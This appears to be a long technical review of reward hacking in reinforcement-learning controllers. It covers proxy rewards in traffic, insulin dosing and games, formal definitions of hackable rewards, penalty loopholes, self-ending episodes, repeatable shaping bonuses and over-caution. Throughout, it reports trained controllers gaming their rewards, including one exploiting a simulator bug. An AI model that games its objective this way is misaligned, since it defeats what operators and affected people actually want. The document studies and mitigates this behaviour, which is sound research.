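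The glucose case is also open to argument. Every five minutes, the controller receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. The proxy is a medical score for the risk of a dangerous episode. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient who struggles to pay for it. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Larger controllers lowered the risk further but used so much more insulin that the total cost went up, though a patient with good insurance might be happy with that result.

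In the game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and their scores rose because the game awards points for passing checkpoints. A misspecified proxy can therefore be harmless if optimizing it also increases the true reward. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, which let them survive without flying.

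The table records what happened as networks grew, but longer training gave a different result for Riverraid. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the reward that undercounts smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell, although the table has a "no" for the same kind of fault. In the traffic tasks, they also labelled trained controllers as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, in order to build a test for detectors of bad controllers. With misweighted rewards, 7 of 10 controllers were problematic on the merging road and 9 of 12 on a second road with a bottleneck. Those labels don't show that larger networks did worse, but they suggest that "one in four" underestimates the harm from wrong weights.

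They also tried making controllers more capable in other ways. In traffic, they rounded each acceleration to a coarse or fine grid. In the epidemic, they increased the share of people tested, which gave the controller better information. Finer control lowered the true reward, and more testing tended to lower it slightly. The proxy reward stayed about the same in both experiments, whereas it had risen with larger networks.

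The abrupt falls, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, matter most to an engineer who tests a small controller and then trains a bigger one. For the merging road, the controller they chose as a trustworthy reference had one hidden layer of four units. An engineer who tested only networks of that size would have little warning of how a larger one behaves with the same reward.

The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is informative, but a high value does not rule out hacking. Pan and colleagues computed this correlation over 30 runs, once for a controller less than 1% of the way through training and once for the version with the highest proxy reward. Hacking occurred even where the correlation was significantly positive. The correlation was lower after training but still high, except for the merging car, where it was negative. Negatively correlated pairs showed the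 most hacking.

### When two reward functions can disagree

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

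Let J₁ be the proxy objective and J₂ the true one. The rewards are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that replacing π with π′ increases J₁ but decreases J₂. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is better under the true objective, but it never scores the worse one higher.

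The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worth less to the owner than a set that scores lower. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also ignore differences in value between rooms if they are small enough. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards each with 1 is unhackable, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the kitchen alone below cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth less together.

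The set of policies matters as much as the rewards. Suppose the invented three-speed server from earlier has a reward equal to minus the power in watts, minus c times the share of late requests. The correct c is 100, but the designer writes 200.

| Policy | True reward (c = 100) | Proxy reward (c = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | −140 | −240 |
| Middle | −76 | −77 |
| Fast | −100 | −100 |
| 30% slow, 70% middle | −95.2 | −125.9 |

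Both rewards rank the three fixed speeds in the same order (middle, fast, slow), so the pair is unhackable when the controller can use only those speeds. If the controller can also choose speeds at random, it can use the mixture in the last row. The pair is then hackable, because the mixture scores higher than fast under the true reward but lower under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. They describe each policy by its visit counts, meaning how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Expected return is the sum of those counts multiplied by the rewards, so policies with equal returns lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts. Two rewards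 that rank policies differently have surfaces tilted relative to each other. If a policy's visit counts can change slightly in every direction, some small change will raise its return under one reward and lower it under the other.

Looking only at policies that nearly maximise the proxy doesn't help, because those policies can also vary slightly in every direction. Using a finite list of policies does, because for any true reward and almost any such list, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the visit counts on the list not all lie on one line.

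The theorem does not predict that a controller will exploit its reward. In the server example, the middle speed is still best under both rewards, so the doubled penalty does no harm. The definition also treats a proxy that undervalues a good policy the same as one that overvalues a bad policy, although the second is much more worrying. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking. The theorem mainly shows that a designer can't simplify the true objective and still keep a general guarantee.

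Whether training reaches the bad policies depends on its path. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same visit counts to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to policies that never act at random. Training starts somewhere inside and moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and must turn to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. A small change in the proxy can also send the path to a different corner, which would look like a sudden change in behaviour.

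One study tested how often optimising a proxy reward harder eventually lowers the true reward in small artificial systems, such as grids, trees and random networks of states. For each system, the researchers drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That figure includes any fall, however slight.

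Stopping training early can prevent the fall in true reward. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that stops training when further gains in the proxy become too small relative to the change in behaviour. The designer has to supply an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. With a correct limit, the rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the system. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

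### Keeping the controller close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how designers work. A designer imagines how the system normally behaves and writes a reward that seems right for that behaviour. The paper represents normal behaviour by a reference policy, such as a model of human driving, and calls a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a controller optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

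This definition sets a practical standard, since an operator should keep the old controller if the new one does worse. It also allows the proxy to be completely wrong in situations that the reference policy never reaches. Under human-like driving, average speed correlates well with commute time, because people hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. Training on average speed produces a controller that does make cars stop there indefinitely, and the correlation breaks down. The negative correlation that Pan and colleagues found on the merging road is consistent with this, because they sampled their own partly and fully trained controllers rather than human-like driving.

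The remedy follows from the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty for spending time in situations that are rare under the reference policy, and train the controller to maximise

J(π, proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and χ² measures how far the controller's visit frequencies have moved from the reference policy's. Each state and action has a ratio of the controller's frequency to the reference policy's, and χ² is the average of that ratio over the controller's own visits, minus 1.

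Suppose a car stands on the ramp 1% of the time under the reference policy. A controller that raises this to 2% has a √χ² of about 0.1, while one that raises it to 50% has a √χ² of about 4.9. With r = 0.9, λ is 0.44σ, so the penalties are about 0.04σ and 2.1σ. With r = 0.5, λ is 0.87σ and both penalties double, so a controller with a worse proxy should stay closer to the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that if a controller's proxy reward exceeds the reference policy's by more than this penalty, its true reward is also higher than the reference policy's. Training may still fail to find such a controller, and the proof covers only controllers that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes reaches.

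They tested the method on several systems, including three of Pan and colleagues'. For glucose, they swapped the roles of the two rewards, making the patient's health the true reward and using a proxy that put the cost of insulin first. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Controller | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
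|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on unusual actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on unusual states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty on states and actions, all three controllers did far worse than the reference policy. With the penalty, the traffic and glucose controllers achieved about 85% of the improvement that a controller trained on the true reward made over the reference policy, but the epidemic controller achieved only about 11%. Each figure comes from the best of several penalty strengths, and an operator who can't measure the true reward would have trouble picking the best one.

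Penalising only unusual actions, as developers of language models commonly do, gave essentially no improvement in the epidemic or glucose systems. For example, a glucose controller can give slightly less insulin at every step. Each dose looks almost normal, but over some hours the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual states detects this drift.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method assumes that the designer knows r reasonably well. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward consistent with a given r and train the controller to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. The resulting formula is similar to the original but has a different penalty. Across five test systems, including the traffic, epidemic and glucose ones, their controllers got better worst-case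 returns than those trained with the original method, as expected from optimising for the worst case. Liu and colleagues also report higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of correlations.

Both methods also need a reference policy worth staying close to, which many plants have in their old control system. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies the case where the only reference policy is poor, and corrects the reward instead. The method collects preferences between runs of the proxy-trained controller and runs of the reference policy, then learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for steps the proxy scored too highly. On Pan and colleagues' tasks it matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, though the preferences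 came from a statistical model of human preferences, not from people. The result suggests that a proxy that produces terrible behaviour may be wrong about only a few kinds of step, such as standing still on a ramp.

### Planted faults and stronger optimisers

Pan and colleagues wrote the faulty rewards themselves, knowing the true rewards, so their five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often working engineers get a reward wrong. An engineer might have noticed that average speed can stay high while a car is stopped, or might have fixed the reward after watching one simulation.

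Newer experiments have mostly kept the same design. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) deliberately builds a gap between proxy and true reward into a small cleaning task to measure a remedy's effect exactly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adds false sources of reward to three standard simulated-robot tasks to imitate a broken sensor or a controller that tampers with its own reward. Planting a fault is a reasonable way to test a remedy, but it doesn't show how often faults occur naturally.

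Karwowski and colleagues used random rewards rather than hand-picked ones, and still found a fall in 19.3% of cases. But engineers don't draw rewards at random, and the systems were tiny, so this figure is no better as an estimate for a cooling plant. The Riverraid bug is better evidence on this point, because the agents found a fault in the simulator that the researchers had not designed into the reward.

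An imperfect simulator can cause the same kind of failure even when the reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation of a simulator in the same way as a hackable pair: one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower on the real system. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. Here, even a finite set of policies offers no general guarantee of avoiding it.

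*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang et al., 2024) describes learned controllers of this type that were used in a highway test of 100 automated vehicles, the largest field test of traffic smoothing as of 2023. Their development went from simulation to the road and included reward shaping. So although Pan and colleagues' stopped car existed only in software, the step from a simulated highway to a real one is realistic.

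The claim that stronger optimisers exploit more has since gained theoretical support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, unless the designer conveys an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable maximiser of the proxy does worse than a policy chosen with no information about the reward. If the maximiser's capability is limited enough, the same imperfect proxy can improve on current performance. The result concerns extremes, and it gives an engineer no way to tell whether a particular network for a particular server is already too capable.

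*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true reward that a class of policies allows from the gap that a given algorithm reaches. A bigger network can widen the largest possible gap, but the gap reached also depends on how the algorithm searches and for how long. This may be why Pan and colleagues saw different results for network size and training time in Riverraid.

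Research on control tasks in 2025 and 2026 has focused mainly on remedies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues again describe cars blocking highway ramps when the reward is average speed, which supports the basic mechanism but not the claim about size. The task-offloading study by Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru even suggests the opposite. In its simplest system, a perfect learner of the class-blind reward came closer to the lowest possible cost than the ordinary trained controllers did, so optimising a badly flawed reward more thoroughly made the result somewhat better. That reward counted the right events, late tasks, and got only their relative importance wrong. Better learning therefore still prevented some of the lateness that the operator cared about, whereas passengers in a car stopped on a ramp get no similar benefit.

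## Loopholes in penalties, episode endings and self-chosen targets

The car that stopped on the ramp exploited a reward that measured the wrong thing. A reward that measures the right things can still have loopholes, because the formula that turns the measurements into a score can be faulty. Designers can find several of these faults with simple arithmetic.

### Fines that cost less than compliance

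If the invented server's reward subtracts only power use and a fixed penalty of c per late request, the slow speed scores highest whenever c is below about 35.4. With c = 30, for example, slow scores −70 and middle −75.3, so a well-trained controller makes every request late. Longer training won't help, because the controller has already found the best policy for this reward.

A penalty that is high enough at first can become too low when the workload changes. If heavier requests raise the middle speed's power from 75 W to 95 W while slow stays at 40 W, the threshold the penalty must exceed rises from 35.4 to about 55.6. A controller trained with c = 50 would meet the promise under the old workload, but retraining it on the new workload with the same reward would teach it to break that promise.

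The same trade appears in simulated buildings, where the controller saves energy by letting rooms drift outside their comfort limits. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), controllers with a fixed weight of 2 on comfort violations used less energy and broke the limits more than controllers whose weight had risen to 100. In a milder example, from one run in *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (2022), the controller stopped heating slightly earlier than the computed optimum did. It used 10.29 kWh, compared with 10.66 for the optimum, but caused 13.2 kelvin-hours of discomfort (degrees outside the limits multiplied by hours) instead of 12.4.

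*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) tried several penalty weights on five simulated robot tasks. Weights of 0.1 or less often gave higher reward and more constraint violations, while weights of 1 to 100 usually gave fewer violations and lower reward. In the HalfCheetah task, which simulates a running robot, violations fell quickly at first, then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 training steps as the reward increased. An engineer who checked only early training could have concluded that the penalty was working.

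A flat penalty also doesn't increase with lateness. Once a request on the server has taken 80 ms, the penalty is c whether it finishes a millisecond later or an hour later. If other requests are waiting, the controller maximizes its reward by serving those that can still finish on time and leaving the late one at the back of the queue, perhaps indefinitely.

The graduated delay term in *Learning to Remember* has a version of this problem. It penalizes average delays above 50 ms, but the penalty stops growing once the term reaches −1. This happens at 250 ms if the formula takes delays in seconds and at 50.2 ms if it takes them in milliseconds. Either way, averages of 300 ms and 3 seconds get the same delay score. A separate term for successful requests partly compensates by counting any request that takes more than 20 seconds as a failure.

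A penalty can instead grow with the size of the violation. *Gym-ANM* (2021), a set of simulated electricity networks, adds up how far each voltage lies outside its permitted range and how far each line's power flow exceeds its rating, then multiplies the total by a large weight. On the server, a similar penalty might be d for every millisecond beyond 80. Slow requests are 20 ms late, so this penalty is also too low if d is below roughly 1.75. It can also be too lenient on small violations, since a speed that finished every request in 81 ms would break the promise every time but incur a penalty of only d per request. Combining a fixed penalty with a growing one covers both cases, but the designer must then set two numbers, and setting them too high makes the controller over-cautious.

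### Runs that are cheaper to end than to continue

Designers often end a simulated run when something goes badly wrong, such as a robot falling over. This saves computing time and improves the training data. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained animated characters to move, points out that without this, much of the data from early in training would show characters struggling on the ground. After a fall, the character gets zero reward for the rest of the run, which discourages falling because staying upright earns positive rewards.

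If every step carries a penalty, however, a controller can gain by ending the run early, because it avoids further penalties. Suppose the server's simulator ends the run when the queue overflows. With c = 100, the middle speed incurs a penalty of 76 per step, or 7,600 over an endless run with a discount factor of 0.99. Even if the designer adds a penalty of 1,000 for an overflow, overflowing gives a smaller total penalty than running at the middle speed whenever at least 15 steps remain, ignoring the penalties incurred while the queue fills.

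*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrates this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must keep balanced upright. When each step carried a penalty and leaving the permitted region ended the run, a false optimum appeared in which the controller drove the pendulum out of the region to avoid further penalties. The paper argues that earlier work had not stressed this danger enough, even though many standard tasks combine early endings with both positive and negative rewards.

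The same problem can arise in controlling cooling plants. In one task from *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the controller must keep the chilled water within a temperature range, and the simulator ends the run if it fails. If the reward in such a task were minus the power used, the controller could improve its score by letting the water go out of range as soon as possible.

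The learning algorithm contributes to the problem, because many algorithms estimate the future reward from each state and set the estimate to zero once a run has ended. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) observes that this zero can make failure look valuable, depending on the rewards in normal operation. His method deliberately assigns a lower value instead, and it reliably learned good policies in simulations and on real robots. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a theoretical paper, reaches a matching result for idealised agents, which seek their own termination when rewards are negative and avoid it when rewards are positive.

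The usual fix is a survival reward, also called an alive bonus, which adds a constant to the reward at every step. On the server, a bonus of 80 raises the middle speed's reward per step from −76 to +4, so ending the run now gives up positive reward. The bonus affects the ranking of controllers only when their runs differ in length, because controllers that never end the run all receive it equally often.

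A per-step bonus can cause trouble in tasks that are supposed to end. Suppose a drone earns a reward of 10 for completing an inspection and 0.2 for each step in the air, with a discount factor of 0.99. Finishing after 50 steps gives a return of about 14, while hovering forever gives 20, so the drone maximises its return by never finishing. If the bonus is 0.05 per step instead, finishing gives about 8 and hovering gives 5, so finishing is better. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs or delayed endings.

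The size of the survival bonus can also affect learning when staying in the air is part of the task. Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, trained simulated four-rotor drones to fly to a point and hover. Their baseline used a survival bonus of 0.05 per step. For a slower, smoother controller meant for inspections, they cut it to 0.01 to make training less likely to get stuck in a local minimum, a mediocre policy that no small change improves. They also changed several other reward terms and the ending conditions, so their results don't isolate the effect of the bonus.

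Even with a survival bonus, a step's reward can be negative. In the baseline formula, the positive terms, including the bonus, add up to at most 0.8, while the penalty for jerky motor commands can reach 1.6. Jerky flying can therefore leave some incentive to crash early in training.

### Progress bonuses that a controller can collect twice

When success is far off, designers often reward progress towards it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a boat-racing program circled a lagoon to hit targets that kept reappearing, and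 scored 20% more on average than human players.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplify the bicycle problem to a row of positions leading to a goal with a reward of 100. Each step has a reward of −1, and each step forward earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the cyclist can earn more than 100 by repeating them often enough. If each step back also loses 3, the round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as it earned before the designer added the bonus.

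Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding the potential-based bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) described earlier does not change which policies are optimal. For the cyclist, the potential Φ(s) could be minus the distance to the goal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus that depends on the move may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the system.

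To prove the first part, let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return after taking action a in state s. The shaping bonus changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same.

Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), however many loops the cyclist makes. This sum still depends on the final state, so for tasks that end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also requires the potential to be zero in every state that ends a run. Otherwise the controller would gain by ending in a state with a high potential. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee also assumes the potential stays fixed during training. Many newer methods instead revise their guidance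 as the controller learns.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested these points on small grid worlds in which an agent must find a gap in a wall or a line of lava. They set the potential to minus the remaining distance, scaled to −1 at the start. One version of the reward kept the gains from moving closer and ignored the losses from moving away. Shuttling between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and gains about 0.118 each time. Repeated forever with a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth

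0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

The agent earns at most 1 for reaching the goal and about 1 in progress bonuses along a direct route, and discounting reduces both. All 20 training runs with this bonus failed to learn the task.

The proper potential-based bonus also had problems. Lava ends the run, so its potential has to be zero, while every other cell has a negative potential. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore earns a bonus of about +0.5, compared with about +0.12 for the best step forward. The bonuses still add up to the same total over a whole run, so lava is never the best choice. But an untrained controller has not learned this, and with straight-line distance as the potential, deaths in lava more than doubled early in training. Such failures are acceptable in simulation but may not be when a controller learns on a live plant.

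Whether shaping helped also depended on the potential. In the lava task, a potential based on the shortest walkable route sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, gave no clear benefit. Even with the route-based potential, some agents with a narrow field of view got stuck in loops in the wall task. A possible cause was that, with a negative potential, discounting gives agents a small bonus for standing still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized instead, but the loops remained. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy.

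A designer who can't construct a potential can instead make each progress bonus available only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that a one-time milestone bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which route the controller takes. If the bonus is large enough, the controller may detour to a milestone that the task didn't require.

### Penalties that shrink when a limit is broken

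Early endings can also be a deliberate way to enforce limits. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to walk over lunar terrain and reach a given position. They use a method called constraints as terminations, which multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The factor δ is zero when the robot respects every limit and grows with the worst violation. It reaches at most 0.25 for limits such as leg speed and 1 for events such as a fall, which wipe out all future reward. (The paper calls the second group hard constraints, although nothing forbids the actions that lead to them.)

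The method weakens ordinary penalties when the robot breaks a limit. Suppose the reward subtracts 0.4 for heavy use of power. If the robot also exceeds a torque limit and δ rises to 0.25, the power penalty falls to 0.3, and at δ = 1 it disappears. High torque and high power tend to occur together, so the power penalty shrinks when the robot strains its motors. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that the formula creates a local incentive to break limits.

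The effect depends on the rest of the reward, because δ shrinks positive and negative task rewards by the same proportion. With a steady reward of +0.3 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 30, and a single violation with δ = 0.25 cuts it to 22.5. With a steady reward of −0.3, the same violation improves the return from −30 to −22.5. Breaking a limit therefore raises the return when the rewards from that point on add up to less than zero, which is likely early in training, when a robot uses power without achieving much. The inverted pendulum has the same problem, except that here a violation only partly ends the episode.

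Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this problem by making every reward term zero or positive. Instead of subtracting a penalty for power P, they add a reward proportional to exp(−P/μ), with μ set to half the motors' nominal peak power. The return can therefore never be negative, and a violation can only reduce it. They treat jerky movement and poor stability the same way.

The new form also has drawbacks. The power reward falls from 1 to 0.37 as power rises from zero to half the peak, but only from 0.37 to 0.14 as power rises from half to the full peak, so a given saving in power adds least to the reward when the robot is using the most. A robot that stands still also collects the full rewards for low power and smooth movement, which act much like a survival reward, so the task reward has to outweigh them. It evidently did here, since on easy terrain the trained robot placed its arm within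 about 3 cm of the target on average.

In 5,000 simulated runs, the robot never fell or broke any other limit in the stricter group. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also trained versions with some limits removed, but they report no version with ordinary penalties. The case for non-negative terms therefore rests on the algebra, which is convincing for the sign of the return. A large enough survival reward would also fix the sign, but nobody has compared the two approaches.

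### Targets that the controller sets for itself

The controller in *Learning to Remember* runs on top of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing services across many servers. Every minute it chooses a target for processor utilisation of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and Kubernetes adds or removes copies of the service to move towards that target. A lower target means more copies and usually shorter delays. The reward includes an efficiency term with a weight of 0.25, which depends on the actual utilisation u and the chosen target T:

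efficiency = 1 if u is within 10 points of T, otherwise exp(−((u − T)/50)²)

Shaikh, Reali and Femminella, who designed the controller, deliberately centred the reward term on the target the controller chooses. They argue that pursuing one fixed utilisation often makes the controller and Kubernetes work against each other, so the number of copies keeps swinging. Their term rewards the controller for choosing a target and then providing the capacity to hold it.

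The controller can exploit this because the four targets and their margins cover everything from 20% to 100%. A service running at 25% can get the full efficiency reward with a target of 30%, and one running at 75% can get it with a target of 70%. Within that range, the efficiency term measures how well the service matches its chosen target, not waste. Below 20%, the service loses little reward. At a steady 16%, the term gives 0.92 with a target of 30%, compared with 0.31 if the designer had fixed the target at 70%. After weighting, the difference is about 0.15 per step, a noticeable share of the trained controller's average reward of 0.73.

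The trained controllers chose the 30% target on most steps, and their average utilisation was about 16%. They may have been exploiting the term, or they may have chosen a low target because it shortens delays, which have more than twice the term's weight. They weren't especially wasteful, running about 12 copies on average, while KEDA, a standard autoscaler that reacts to the request rate, ran about 47 for a similar average delay. Separating the two explanations would require training a controller with a fixed target or with a penalty for each copy.

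The paper's test of its weights can't settle the question. Shaikh and colleagues raised and lowered each of the four weights by 50% and recalculated the average rewards. The controllers' ranking stayed the same in all twelve configurations. It also held in all 81 combinations when they varied the weights together, where the proposed controller's smallest lead was 0.067. The proposed controller's average reward changed by 0.449 when they varied the delay weight, 0.230 for efficiency, 0.120 for successful requests and 0.055 for stability.

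These figures come from rescoring finished runs with new weights, without retraining any controller. They show that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact scoring weights, but a controller trained with a different efficiency weight might choose other targets and run a different number of copies. Every version of the score also kept the self-chosen target, so a controller that had exploited it would have received the same inflated efficiency score in each version.

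## When penalties make a controller too cautious

When the invented server's reward subtracts only power and a fine of c for each late request, the middle speed is best for c between about 35.4 and 2,500. A higher fine makes the controller too cautious. At c = 10,000, the 1% of requests that are late at middle speed lower the score as much as 100 W of power would, so middle speed scores −175 and fast scores −100. The server therefore runs fast all the time and uses a third more power than it would at middle speed.

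The upper end of the range is the saving divided by the risk, or 25 W / 0.01 = 2,500. If heavier traffic raises the share of late requests at middle speed to 2%, which the operator still accepts, the upper end falls to 1,250. A controller retrained with c = 2,000 would then stop using the middle speed, although the same fine worked well before.

Excess caution can also have causes other than a penalty that is set too high. Sometimes the useful behaviour has the higher return, but the learner stops trying it because its poor early attempts incurred heavy penalties. Sometimes the designer adds a safety margin for prediction errors, which rules out useful actions whatever the reward. Controllers with these different problems can behave identically, but lowering the penalty is the right fix only when the penalty is set too high.

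### Rewards that make caution pay

A weak incentive to do the job has the same effect as a strong penalty. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), the reward has penalties for collision risk, for departing from a desired speed, and for unnecessary lane changes and acceleration. The paper warns that a small weight on desired speed produces a car that crawls or doesn't move at all. The driver model in *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) would also have learned to brake to a standstill if the designers hadn't added a minimum required speed. Its reward started from a base of 2 and subtracted penalties such as those for collisions and hard acceleration, so a stationary car would have lost little reward. The designers set the minimum speed low enough that the car could still avoid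 a collision by braking gently.

Discounting can also encourage a controller to wait. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trains a legged robot to reach a target within a time limit. The reward for arriving comes at the end of the run, while penalties accumulate throughout and are larger when the robot walks. Discounting makes later penalties count for less, so the robot gains by delaying the walk. To counter this, the designers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

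A reward can also pay a controller for beating a limit that it only had to meet. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks*, simulated a base station with four radio units. The controller decides which units to put to sleep and for how long, from 71 microseconds to a second. The operator limits the average share of dropped packets for some users and sets a minimum average throughput for the others. Their simplest reward is

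r = energy saving − (drop rate − allowed drop rate) − (throughput shortfall)

The allowed drop rate and the required throughput are constants here, so changing either one shifts every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best. The controller gets the same reward for preventing a drop the operator would have accepted as for preventing one that breaks the limit.

Levina and colleagues replaced these terms with reward machines, which are small automata that make the reward depend on past performance. Each one works like a counter from 0 to L. The counter rises when the network does worse than the limit and falls when it does better. The size of each change is L times the difference, rounded to a whole number. The penalty is the counter divided by L. The counter can't go below zero, so once the controller has made up for past violations, doing even better doesn't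 reduce the penalty further. The controller also receives the counter as part of its state.

With L = 100, the controller saved the most energy of the four tested and stayed close to the limits, allowing temporary violations in difficult conditions. With L = 10, the memory was too coarse to help, and the controller was even more cautious than one trained with self-adjusting penalties (Lagrange multipliers).

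Rounding may partly explain the coarse controller's caution. Suppose the allowed drop rate is 4% and the network drops 34% of packets in one step. The penalty rises to 0.3 with either counter. If the network then drops nothing, the fine counter returns to zero in eight steps, but the coarse one never does, because 10 × 0.04 rounds to zero. The controller therefore cannot make up for a single bad step. However, Levina and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.2, at which a penalty two steps away counts for only 4% of its full value. A lingering penalty should therefore have had little influence on training, and the caution may have another cause.

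### Learners that stop trying

Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, worked out ranges for the weights within which the best policy for the reward is also the best policy for the operator. In their test, three simulated agents must cover three landmarks without colliding, using as few moves as possible. A run ends when they succeed, collide or run out of time. The reward has four weights: α for covering the landmarks, λ for a collision, a cost m for each move, and β for guidance, which pays the agents for getting closer. Without discounting, the conditions are

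λ > α,  m < α/τ,  β = 0

where τ is the highest total number of moves that a policy known to respect the limits needs. The reasoning is simple. A successful run earns α and loses less than α in movement costs, so it scores above zero. Standing still scores exactly zero. A run that ends in a collision scores below zero, even if the agents reach the landmarks in the same step.

Ni and colleagues set α = 10, λ = 10.5, m = 0.12 and β = 0, then changed one weight at a time.

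| Weight changed | New value | Within the conditions? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty λ | 1.05 | No | More collisions |
| Collision penalty λ | 105 | Yes | Collisions still avoided, but more moves |
| Movement cost m | 1.2 | No | More runs failed to cover the landmarks |
| Movement cost m | 0.012 | Yes | No reduction in moves |
| Guidance β | 0.35 | No | More failures and more moves |

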